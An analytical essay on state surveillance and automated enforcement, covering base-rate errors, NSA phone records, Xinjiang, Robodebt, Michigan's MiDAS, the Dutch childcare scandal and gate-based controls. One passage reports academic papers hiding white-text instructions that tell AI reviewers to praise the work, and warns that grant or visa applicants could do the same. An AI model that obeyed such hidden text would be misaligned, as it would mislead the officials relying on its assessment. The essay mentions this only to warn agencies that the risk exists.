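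Privacy International infers that the agencies' systems can probably also judge sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. That is a reasonable guess, since commercial products do these things. Ball argues that whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. He is right about reading, which even a poor country can afford at the prices above. But his scenario of mass arrests at a protest also requires purchased personal data, informants in private chat groups (AI-run accounts, in his version) and enough police to detain people, none of which a government gets by reading more messages.

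### Seeing without categories

The officials Scott describes recorded people in simple categories, such as surnames, acres and able-bodied men, so that a distant clerk could tally the records. If machines can read people's own words, the state may no longer need those categories.

*Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with statistics. A statistician decides which variables to measure, such as age or occupation, before sending out a survey. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, learns patterns from examples and can work with text, images and sensor readings that nobody has sorted into variables. Categories can then emerge from the data, so the state no longer has to "flatten" society to make it legible. One city used residents' Google searches about food poisoning to choose which restaurants to inspect.

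The same can be done with letters. A model turns each letter into a long list of numbers, so that letters about similar things get similar numbers, and a second program groups letters whose numbers are close. A city might discover that 300 people are complaining about the smell from one canal, even though its complaint form has boxes only for noise, litter and lighting. The Irish smallholder who described his land as a "farm of one cow" could keep his own wording, and a tax office could compare it with thousands of similar descriptions.

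*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) makes a more hopeful version of the argument. It contrasts "thin" descriptions, such as a test score, with the "thick" descriptions that anthropologists write, which include the context that gives an action its meaning. Institutions rely on thin descriptions because only people could write and interpret thick ones, and there were never enough people. LLMs partly remove this limit. The paper lists several remaining problems, including how to keep the context and allow for more than one interpretation.

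One objection is that the model also simplifies. According to *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, AI still maps a messy world onto categories and patterns, and the result may be legible to a machine but not to the person in charge. Törnberg and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which trained a program on past job applicants to pick new ones. The company had removed applicants' gender from the data, but the program inferred it from subtle cues and rejected women. A ministry that replaces 83,000 readers with one model also replaces their different prejudices with a single set. Human readers who misjudge a dialect will do so in different ways, and some will notice, whereas a model will probably misjudge it in much the same way in every letter.

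The other objection is that the categories have moved from the form to the decision, because somebody still has to choose among a few options. A benefits officer can pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. Two applicants may write very different accounts of losing their jobs, but both get one of these three answers, because the law and the payment system allow no others.

I think this objection is correct but smaller than it looks, since it matters when the simplifying happens.

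If a form has space for a parent to explain that she cancelled her flight because of an illness, the tax authority learns a fact missing from its travel data, and an official who reads the explanation can choose the right one of three options. Without that space, the official would choose the wrong one.

Fixed categories are also useful to the people they describe. Törnberg and colleagues point out that when a government records race as a variable, however crudely, critics can see it and argue about it. If a network instead learns a cluster of features that happens to track race, critics have no column to remove or rule to challenge. Assam's cut-off date of 25 March 1971 was harsh, but every applicant knew what it was and could argue about it before a judge.

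### Letters written by machines

Language models lower the cost of writing text as well as reading it, so people can send governments far more than before. Mass submissions could overwhelm an office even without these models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules on the equal treatment of internet traffic, and received more than 22 million. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used simple software to submit 7.7 million of them under invented names. Many of the other fakes shared the same wording, which made them easier to spot, but a language model can word each one differently.

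Much of the new text will come from people with real complaints. In 2025 a British service called Objector offered AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. If a council spends 15 minutes on each objection, an increase from 200 a month to 2,000 would raise the time needed from 50 hours to 500, the work of more than three full-time staff.

A model can read all 2,000 letters for less than a dollar and report that they make 14 different points, but it can't determine whether the points are true. Models sometimes invent court decisions, so a planner has to look up any that might affect the outcome. If one letter in ten contains a claim that takes half an hour to check, checking alone takes the council 100 hours a month, twice the time it used to spend reading everything.

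People can also write text to manipulate the model that reads it. In 2025 journalists found academic papers that contained hidden instructions, in white or tiny type, telling AI reviewers to praise the work. An applicant for a grant or a visa could do the same, so an agency that uses a model to sort its mail has to check for text hidden from human readers.

Forged papers are harder to deal with. Making a convincing payslip or doctor's note used to take some skill, but image software can now do it in seconds. Better reading does not help much, because a good forgery contains the same information as a real document. The agency has to check with the source, for instance by comparing a payslip with the wages the employer reported to the tax office. This works well for people with regular jobs and bank accounts, but badly for the self-employed, for refugees, and for women like those in Assam whose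 only proof of their link to their fathers was a certificate from a village council. They lose the most when officials stop trusting paper, because nobody else holds a record that could confirm their documents.

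## Selecting suspects and the problem of rare events

A model that reads the messages of ten million people and flags one in a hundred gives officials about 100,000 names. How many of those people have the trait officials are looking for depends on the model's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of the population with that trait. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate model flags mostly people without the trait.

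### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 1,000 of the ten million are plotting an attack, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of the plotters and 99% of everybody else. It flags 990 plotters. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,000 people, or 99,990. Its precision, the share of flagged people who really are plotters, is

990 ÷ (990 + 99,990) ≈ 1%

Catching the last ten plotters would hardly raise precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters. But if the test correctly cleared 99.99% of innocent people, it would wrongly flag only about 1,000 of them, and precision would rise to about 50%.

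Common offences are much easier to find than rare ones. The table compares the plotters with a million people, a tenth of the same population, who have made a mistake on their tax returns.

| Target | People with the trait | Test is right about them | Test is right about others | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 1,000 | 99% | 99% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
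| Plotters | 1,000 | 99% | 99.99% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Tax errors | 1,000,000 | 99% | 99% | 990,000 | 90,000 | 92% |
| Tax errors | 1,000,000 | 80% | 90% | 800,000 | 900,000 | 47% |

Because tax errors are much more common than plotters, a mediocre test for tax errors is about as precise as a nearly perfect test for plotters. The tax office can also check a return against an employer's figures, and an honest taxpayer who is wrongly flagged may only receive a letter.

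A list with 1% precision still has some value, since someone on it is about 98 times as likely to be a plotter as a person picked at random. Doctors use screening tests with low precision because the next step is only another test. The next step for the police is an investigation, and at 40 hours per name, 100,980 names would keep about 2,000 investigators busy for a year.

Running a second, equally good test on the flagged people would cut the innocent ones to about 1,000, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, and both would probably flag a journalist who writes about extremists.

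### American telephone records

The best-documented search for terrorists in bulk data is the NSA's collection of American telephone records, which began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2006, phone companies handed over nearly all their call records every day under secret court orders. The records included the two phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

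NSA analysts started from a "seed" rather than scoring everyone in the database. A seed was a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had approved because of a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The software then found every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second) and every number in contact with those (the third). If each number has 75 new contacts, the hops contain 75, 5,625 and about 420,000 numbers. The agency used nearly 300 seeds in 2012, which at that rate would reach more than 120 million numbers.

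Being within three hops of a seed is therefore a very weak signal. If the database held 300 million numbers, 40% of them would be that close. Even if those included every plotter's number, being in the group would make someone only two and a half times as likely to be a plotter. A direct call to a seed is much stronger evidence, but investigators could find those calls by asking phone companies for that one number's records.

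The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined the programme with access to classified files. *Statement of David Medine* (2014), its chairman's testimony to Congress, reports that the board found no threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Intelligence agencies had given the board twelve success stories. The records arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one of them, which involved Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had donated to al-Shabab but was not planning an attack. In most of the other cases, the records repeated what the FBI already knew or saved investigators some time by showing that a foreign suspect had no American contacts.

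One of the twelve was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was reading the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when somebody in the United States wrote to him with urgent questions about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi. Although the email was a strong signal about one man, the case took more than 100 agents, a large part of the FBI's Denver office. The bulk records later supplied a phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

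Defenders of the programme argued that it could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, who had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the CIA had known by early 2000 that he had an American visa and had not told the FBI. The NSA already had the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it.

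Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system in 2015. FCW, a magazine about government technology, reports that the NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, some of them duplicates, by targeting 11 people. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, those records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. The NSA shut the system down in 2019, after it had cost about $100 million and twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

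### Xinjiang

The Chinese government has relied on far weaker signals in Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained and reverse-engineered the app that connects officers to the platform.

Officers use the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious practice. It marks 36 types of people for attention, including those who have returned from abroad, seldom talk to their neighbours or avoid using the front door. Using too much electricity or having WhatsApp on a phone can also lead to an investigation. Much of the system seems to consist of simple rules, for example that an officer should question a driver who is not the car's registered owner, and nearly all of the behaviours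 it flags are legal.

Officers then question the person, search the phone and report back through the app. According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and criminally detained another 706, which together make up about two-thirds of those flagged.

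Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps in Xinjiang held up to a million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Even if as many as 10,000 of the 13 million had been planning violence and the camps held every one of them, 99% of a million detainees would have been innocent of it.

The base-rate argument did not restrain the authorities in Xinjiang because they did not have to prove a case against each person. They were also looking for more than plotters, since the camps, which the government called vocational training centres, existed for political indoctrination, and praying too much was reason enough to be sent there. Low precision limits a government that must justify each arrest or that runs out of investigators, but Xinjiang's government built enough camps and hired enough police to act on its lists.

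### Robodebt and the averaged year

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme that became known as Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing the government money. Welfare overpayments are common, so a low base rate cannot explain these false accusations.

The department that paid benefits had long compared the earnings recipients reported with what employers told the tax office, and treated a discrepancy as a reason to look closer. Each year, compliance officers checked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies by contacting the recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for exact pay dates. But the department had 866,857 discrepancies from just three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to check at that rate.

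Robodebt removed the check. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system took a person's annual earnings from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person was billed unless they could prove that the declaration was right.

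Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had worked full-time for six months and then studied on a student allowance. Suppose someone like her earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then claimed the allowance for the other 13 and correctly declared no income. She would owe nothing, but the system would average her income over the year and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the allowance fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, and often add a 10% penalty.

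Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, examined government data for the royal commission that investigated the scheme and described the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on unemployment benefit had a stable income through the year.

The system also treated a failure to respond as an admission. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department had left out the responsible office's phone number to get people to reply online. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), by late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with.

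A hypothetical case shows why giving people a chance to reply was a poor safeguard. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flagged people owe money, that 40% of people reply whether or not they owe anything, and that every innocent person who replies can prove it. The 32 innocent people who reply are cleared, but the 48 who do not are billed. The office then sends 68 bills, of which only 20, or 29%, are correct. If it asked employers instead, it could send only the 20 correct bills, but it would have to do the work itself. Robodebt passed that work on to the people it accused, who had to find payslips up to five years old.

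Officials had reason to know the rule was wrong. In 2014 government lawyers warned that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department about the proposal, and that a second had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints about the scheme. When tribunal members overturned some of the debts, the department corrected those cases but continued averaging.

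The government gave up the method in November 2019. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.75 billion. A court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had originally budgeted for savings of A$1.7 billion.

### Fraud without intent in Michigan

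Michigan's unemployment agency automated fraud findings in October 2013 with a system called MiDAS. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, who kept a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the figures did not match, and MiDAS recorded fraud without anyone looking at the file. It took her a year and a half to clear her name. In Australia, by contrast, the government itself averaged people's pay and billed them for the difference.

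Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two numbers cannot show. The notices gave no reasons, and according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, some people learned of the accusation only when the state began taking money from their wages or tax refunds. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed them. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of the first 22,427 cases, though some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. When the review ended in August 2017, the error rate was 85% for cases the computer had decided alone and 44% for those involving a person. Even with that involvement, officials approved thousands of false accusations.

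### The Dutch childcare benefit

In the Netherlands, the selection of suspects, the repayment rule and the burden of proof all failed. The tax authority paid parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance and could reclaim the money later. Under its reading of the law, a parent who had not paid her full share could lose the whole year's benefit. If childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a parent who paid €200 too little of the remaining €2,000 could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

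From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch nationality raised a person's score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but was not told why they had scored high. In investigations of suspect childcare agencies, staff assumed that 80% of the parents were cheating. They had made up this base rate, and it made almost any irregularity look like confirmation of cheating.

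Parents had to produce years of paperwork to disprove the accusation, often without learning which document was missing. Parents whom officials labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Many lost their savings and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

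### What better AI can repair

These failures need different remedies. A weak signal, such as three hops of phone calls, needs stronger evidence. A wrong rule, such as averaging, gives the same wrong answer however much data an office has, so someone has to change the rule. Putting the burden of proof on the accused lets both kinds of error stand, so the office should have to check its suspicion before it acts.

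AI helps most with weak signals, because it can weigh more evidence about each person. As in matching records, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds. The odds that a given person is a plotter start at about one to 10,000. Four unrelated facts, each ten times as common among plotters as among other people, would raise those odds to about even, and a fifth such fact would raise them to ten to one. A model could examine five kinds of evidence on ten million people, which no analyst could do.

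The facts are seldom unrelated, though. The journalist who covers extremists reads their channels, phones their members and visits the same countries because of her job. A formula that treated these facts as independent would greatly overstate the odds that she is an extremist. A language model that read her messages would probably identify her as a journalist, which is an improvement on the fixed rules that police use in Xinjiang.

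Rare events also provide few examples for training and testing. Suppose police know of 60 past plotters, train a model on 40 and test it on the other 20, of whom it identifies 18. That is 90%, but with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The 20 are also plotters whom the police caught, and those who escaped may behave differently. A language model needs fewer training examples because it has read about thousands of old cases, but the police would still have only a few on which to test it. They could estimate fairly well how many innocent people the model would flag by running it on a random sample of the public, nearly all of whom are innocent, but they would not know how many plotters it would miss.

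Rarity stops being a problem when the signal is strong enough. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its face recognition cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Only about one passer-by in 1,500 was on a watchlist, yet more than 99% of the alerts were right. Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were black. The cameras compare faces with photographs of people the police are already looking for, so they cannot identify a suspect who has not yet come to police attention.

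Models could also have done the checking that Robodebt skipped. If each of the 866,857 files came to 20,000 tokens, a capable model at $3 per million tokens could have read them all for about $52,000. It could have noticed that a person had started a course in February. It could also have asked the employer for pay dates and drafted a letter explaining the discrepancy, but it could not have obtained payslips from a firm that had closed. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office each time they pay them, so nobody needs to estimate fortnightly earnings.

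An explanation helps only if somebody can act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to a review and publish the rules their systems follow. Any welfare lawyer who saw the income-averaging rule would have recognised the mistake. An AI review of the scheme in 2015 would probably have produced the same objection that the government's own lawyers raised, and officials could have left it out of the Cabinet paper as they did the lawyers' objection.

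Officials also tend to accept the software's answer. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The software may often have been right, but clerks had little time to question it, and overruling a computer means taking responsibility for the decision. A fluent, well-argued explanation from a language model could make officials even less likely to disagree. An office can test for this by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

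Amsterdam ran a careful trial of this kind of scoring, which *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described in June 2025. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 facts about each applicant, left out nationality, gender and age, and could show how much each fact added to the score. The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens. Engineers corrected this by reweighting the training cases, which came from about 3,400 past investigations and so reflected whom caseworkers had chosen to suspect.

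The city dropped the model after a live trial on about 1,600 applications in 2023. The bias had reappeared, this time against Dutch citizens and women. The model would also have led to more investigations than before, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that deserved one.

Precision can also fall after a good trial, as it did when HMRC expanded its child benefit checks. An office can't detect this from the number of flags alone, so it has to investigate a random sample of flagged cases thoroughly before launch and keep doing so afterwards. A sample of 400 is enough to measure precision to within about five percentage points. In Australia, that would have meant asking employers about 400 people before writing to hundreds of thousands.

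## Enforcement by officials and control through gates

Deanna Amato found out about her supposed Robodebt debt when the Australian government kept her whole tax refund. The government didn't need a debt collector to find her, because it already held the money.

Once a government has identified a person, it can act in two ways. It can send officials to visit them, arrest them or seize their property, which takes staff and often a court and a cell. Or it can close a gate, a point where the person needs the state's approval, such as a benefit payment, a licence, a bank account or a checkpoint. Staffing limits how many visits officials can make, but a payment system that blocks 20,000 people can block two million with the same program.

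### Letters to the owners of Monrovia

In 2018 the Liberian tax agency's property tax register for Greater Monrovia, home to more than a million people, listed fewer than 7,000 properties, about 5% of those that owed tax. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe 2021) describes two experiments with the agency that separate what a government gains by identifying owners from what it gains by threatening them.

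In 2014 agents went door to door in one part of the city, recording owners' names and photographing their properties. The Ebola epidemic then delayed the work, and the agency delivered its letters in March 2017 to 421 owners who had never paid. It randomly assigned each property one of four versions. Of the owners who got a general letter addressed to "Dear Property Owners", 2.2% paid. Adding only the owner's name and a photograph of the property, or only the legal penalties, made no measurable difference. When a letter included the name, photograph and penalties, 9.7% paid.

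The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few owners. In a 2025 revision, Okunogbe puts the share who paid at just over 8% and finds that the effect continued into the fourth year. The extra tax covered the cost within one year.

A formula explains why the name and the penalties worked only together. Let *t* be the tax, *a* the penalty for not paying, *p* the chance that the agency discovers the owner has not paid, and *q* the chance that it then makes him pay. Paying is the cheaper choice when

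p × q × (t + a) > t

The owner of a typical home in Monrovia owes about $70 a year, and after a year penalties and interest can add 40%, or $28. Even if he is certain that the agency has identified him, so that *p* is 1, he can expect to save money by ignoring the letter unless he thinks *q* is above 70 ÷ 98, or 71%.

Few owners had reason to expect the agency to close or seize their property. The law allows this only after a court ruling. In practice, officials wrote letters, visited, and at most posted a notice on the building for 72 hours, and they concentrated on the most valuable properties.

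In the other experiment, Okunogbe tried to raise owners' estimate of *q*. Staff looked for 1,382 properties whose owners had paid at least once and then stopped. They had only addresses such as "18th Street", and found 728. In May 2019 the agency sent letters with the name, photograph and penalties to 511 owners. It also told half of them that their property was in the current batch for enforcement. This message raised the share who paid from 20.6% to 27.5%, a difference that chance alone would produce about seven times in 100, and the average payment rose from $67 to $114.

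The gain disappeared the next year. The agency had not acquired the staff or court time to carry out its threat, and owners who ignored the threat probably noticed. *The cost of bureaucratic fragmentation* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a field experiment with 60,317 firms in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Light-touch measures there were no substitute for real cooperation between the tax authorities in raising revenue.

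### Tablets in Ghana and chiefs in Congo

Software can also help officials who visit properties in person. In an average Ghanaian district, only 27% of properties have a number on a named street, and collectors deliver only 43% of property tax bills. One bill gave the location as "Opposite Presec School". *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 trial in Madina, a fairly prosperous municipality. All 56 collectors there received about 145 bills each, six weeks to work on them and an 8% commission. The researchers gave 28 of them, chosen at random, a tablet with a map showing the collector's position and the property's.

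Collectors with tablets delivered 102 bills on average, 27% more than the others. They also brought in 1,685 cedis each, 103% more than the others' 829.

Collectors with tablets spent less time looking for houses and more time going back to talk to owners. They learned who had cash and who accepted the tax, then concentrated on those households. The tablets did not make owners more afraid of the government or more willing to pay. In a model of how collectors divide their hours, a collector with a tablet who kept to the old routine would have raised collections by 46%, while one who spent the saved hours learning about households would have raised them by 77%.

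In Madina, giving a collector a tablet therefore helped about as much as adding a second collector. Software can ease a bottleneck at the last of the six stages without new staff if it takes over the part of the job that wastes existing staff's time. But bribes did not fall, and may have risen. The improvement also started from a low base. On average, owners in Ghana pay only 30% of the bills they receive, and only 22% of local governments had taken any defaulter to court in the previous year.

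Local chiefs in Kananga, a city of over a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, already had the knowledge that Ghana's collectors had to acquire. For *Local Elites as State Capacity*, Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2021) worked with the provincial government during its 2018 property tax campaign. The government randomly assigned 356 neighbourhoods, with about 45,000 properties, to different collectors, including state agents and chiefs. Both groups went door to door, asked for the same tax (about $2 a year for most houses and $9 for better ones) and earned a share of what they deposited.

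State agents got 6.3% of owners to pay. Chiefs got 9.5% to pay and raised 44% more revenue. In other neighbourhoods, state agents first spent half a day with the chief, who went through the register line by line and told them which owners were able to pay and which were willing. Compliance there was 2.2 percentage points higher than where agents worked alone, a gain of about two-thirds of the chiefs' advantage. When the researchers made all collectors visit every house in order, chiefs collected no more than state agents, which suggests that their advantage came from choosing which houses to visit rather than from persuading owners.

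Chiefs were also about two percentage points more likely to take bribes, and the extra tax came entirely from cheaper houses. Balán and colleagues calculate that the government should prefer its own agents only if it considers a dollar of bribes at least 15 times as bad as a dollar of revenue is good. *Local Taxation and Development Finance in the DRC* (Adjisse, Blimpo and Castañeda Dower, 2024) re-examines the data. One of its checks adds 13 neighbourhood characteristics to an analysis supporting the explanation that chiefs knew whom to visit. In the *Response to Adjisse, Blimpo and Castañeda Dower*, the original researchers reply that most of these additions are noise, and that their result returns when a standard method drops 11 of them. The dispute is more about why chiefs did better than about whether they did.

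Weak collection also limits how much money a government can raise by increasing a tax rate. Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel, in *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, randomly assigned 38,028 owners in the same province to different tax bills. They found that the government would raise the most money by cutting the rate by about a third, because many more people would pay.

Most owners in each of these cities paid nothing, even in the most successful groups in Monrovia and Kananga. Dakar's valuation formula had the same problem.

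### Arrests, cells and judges

The United States has far more money and data. The Trump administration aims to deport a million immigrants a year, according to PBS News' *ICE touts record number of deportations in agency's history* (2026). Much of the work falls to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

ICE has bought software to find people. In April 2025 it gave Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS (TechRadar, *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*). Another Palantir tool, ELITE, combines government files with data from commercial brokers and the open internet. According to internal documents, it maps possible targets, compiles a file on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. But the Department of Homeland Security describes it as a source of standardised addresses that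 officers should not use as the main basis for a legally significant decision. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) compares the two accounts and notes that nobody outside the government knows how accurate the tool is, and that officers have also used it to choose whole neighbourhoods to target.

ICE arrested 474,850 people in the year to September 2026, about twice as many as in the year before and four times as many as in 2024. It deported 483,200, up 9% from 442,640, according to ABC News' *ICE reports record immigration arrests, deportations since Trump White House return* (2026). In the earlier year ICE deported about 200,000 more people than it arrested, so many of them must have been arrested by other agencies, chiefly the Border Patrol. As fewer people crossed the border, arrests inside the country, which take more work, replaced those arrests. The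 small rise in deportations therefore doesn't show that most of ICE's extra arrests failed to lead to deportation.

Detention space is one limit on how far the total can rise. ICE had room for 40,000 people in January 2025, held 66,000 on an average day by July 2026, and wants space for 100,000, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026). If ICE detained everyone it arrested and nobody else, 1,300 arrests a day and 66,000 detainees would mean an average stay of about 51 days. At that length, 100,000 places could hold about 720,000 people over a year, and a million people would need nearly 140,000 places. ICE tried to convert warehouses into detention centres but abandoned many of these plans after local opposition. Thirty-seven people died in its custody in the 2026 fiscal year, a record.

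Shorter stays would let ICE detain more people without adding places. With 100,000 places, it could detain a million people a year if each stayed about five weeks. A growing number of detainees give up their cases and agree to leave, and the Migration Policy Institute suggests that bad conditions may be one reason. The administration also refuses to release most detainees on bond, a policy that the Supreme Court has agreed to review.

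Most people who contest their deportation are entitled to a hearing, so judges are another limit. The immigration courts completed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in the 2026 fiscal year, and the government hired more than 300 permanent judges, according to EOIR (2026), the Justice Department office that runs the courts. But Welborn (2026) reported in *Immigration Court Backlog Falls Below 3.5 Million* that the backlog was still just under 3.5 million cases in August. Clearing it at the record pace would take more than three years even if no new cases arrived.

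Some of the speed came from cutting the time people have to prepare. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026) describes hearings at which one judge has dozens or even hundreds of cases a day. The courts held more than 1,300 of these in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. People often got little more than one month's notice of a hearing, down from about six. More people than ever missed their hearings, and judges ordered them deported without hearing their claims. As with Robodebt, officials decide against people who don't respond, which saves a great deal of official time but means that nobody has checked the decisions.

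Part of the queue has also moved to appeals. Pending appeals rose by 61% over the year, to 325,774, according to *Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog* (Soto, 2026). The appeals board completed about 46,400 cases that year, its most in 20 years. At that rate, it would need about seven years to clear the appeals already pending.

The software's effect is hard to find in these totals. ICE hired 12,000 people, according to Direct Message News' *ICE gave 12,000 new hires access to a surveillance tool* (2026), and the government says this more than doubled its number of officers. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, found that new recruits could use ELITE before passing background checks. Arrests also roughly doubled, so there is no sign that each officer arrests more people than before, though many recruits spent part of the year in training. ELITE may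 well save officers hours of searching, as the tablets did in Madina. But the courts' backlog already listed millions of people whom the government wanted to deport, far more than its officers, cells and judges could handle.

### The health code

China's Covid health codes restricted the movements of hundreds of millions of people without officials having to look for them. Hangzhou introduced its version in February 2020 with a sister company of the online retailer Alibaba, and other cities copied it within weeks. Residents entered their identity number, symptoms and recent travel in a phone app. The software compared these with official records and showed a coloured square. Green allowed free movement, yellow usually meant a week at home, and red meant two weeks.

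The codes mattered because people could not easily avoid showing them. Guards, shop assistants and bus drivers asked for them at the doors of metro stations, shops, offices and buses, and grid workers and volunteers did so at housing compounds. Local officials could close a shop that didn't check, so its owner bore the cost of checking. By 2022 many cities also required a negative test from the previous two or three days, and residents queued for tests to keep their codes valid.

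That April, four small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In June, depositors from all over China planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many found that their codes had turned red, although they had not been near an infected person. Some had already reached the city, while others had only scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody had sent them. They posted screenshots online, which caused outrage throughout the country.

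On 22 June the city's discipline commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Two senior officials had made the decision without authority, and the commission punished them and three others who had helped carry it out. If police had instead visited each depositor at home, at four officer-hours per visit, the visits would have taken about 660 working days of officers' time. Police in many provinces would have had to make the visits, and they would have wanted a reason for them.

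The red codes delayed the depositors but did not make them give up. About a thousand gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch on 10 July, and police and men in plain white shirts dragged them away. The authorities began repaying the smaller accounts that week.

### What a gate can and cannot do

A gate's power to make people comply depends on how much they need what is behind it. Many owners in Monrovia who paid property tax wanted a tax clearance certificate, which they needed to bid for a government contract or bring goods through the port. The agency did not have to visit them, but it could not use the certificate to press owners who didn't need one, such as a widow who had one house and imported nothing.

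A government gains more gates as more of daily life passes through a few computer systems. China's courts publish a list of people who have not obeyed a judgment, most of them debtors, and airlines and railways refuse to sell them certain tickets. By the end of 2018, this had blocked 17.5 million purchases of plane tickets. Airlines already check each passenger's identity number, so checking it against one more list takes almost no extra work. Neither this list nor the health code needed advanced AI, because comparing a number with a list is a simple task for a computer.

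The United States has used gates in immigration too, though they can only encourage people to leave, and deporting them still takes officers. In April 2025 the government added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the Social Security Administration's file of dead people, which banks and employers consult. It hoped they would leave once they could not work or use a bank account.

Gates also stop the wrong people, as happened when HMRC suspended child benefit payments, and correcting the mistakes takes staff. If a gate checks ten million people and wrongly stops 1% of them, reviewing those 100,000 cases at 20 minutes each would occupy about 21 full-time officials for a year. Their salaries are a small expense for a government that wants to correct its errors, but one that doesn't can save the money by skipping the reviews. Language models could reduce the staff needed by reading the documents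 people send in.

### Officials who do not carry out orders

Every visit and arrest needs somebody willing to make it, which gives officials some power over their rulers. In March 1920 the German politician Wolfgang Kapp and a group of soldiers seized Berlin and declared a new government. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, the central bank refused to hand over money without a valid signature, and the trade unions called a general strike, and he gave up after four days. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. The court that removed Yoon from office attributed the quick vote to the public's resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police carried out their orders.

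A gate weakens this check even without AI. A policeman sent to stop a depositor from travelling will probably learn what she has done, and may think she is in the right. The guard at a Zhengzhou metro station saw only a red health code, the same one an infected passenger would have, so he had no reason to let her through. Only the few people who changed the codes knew that they were stopping depositors, and the commission named five of them.

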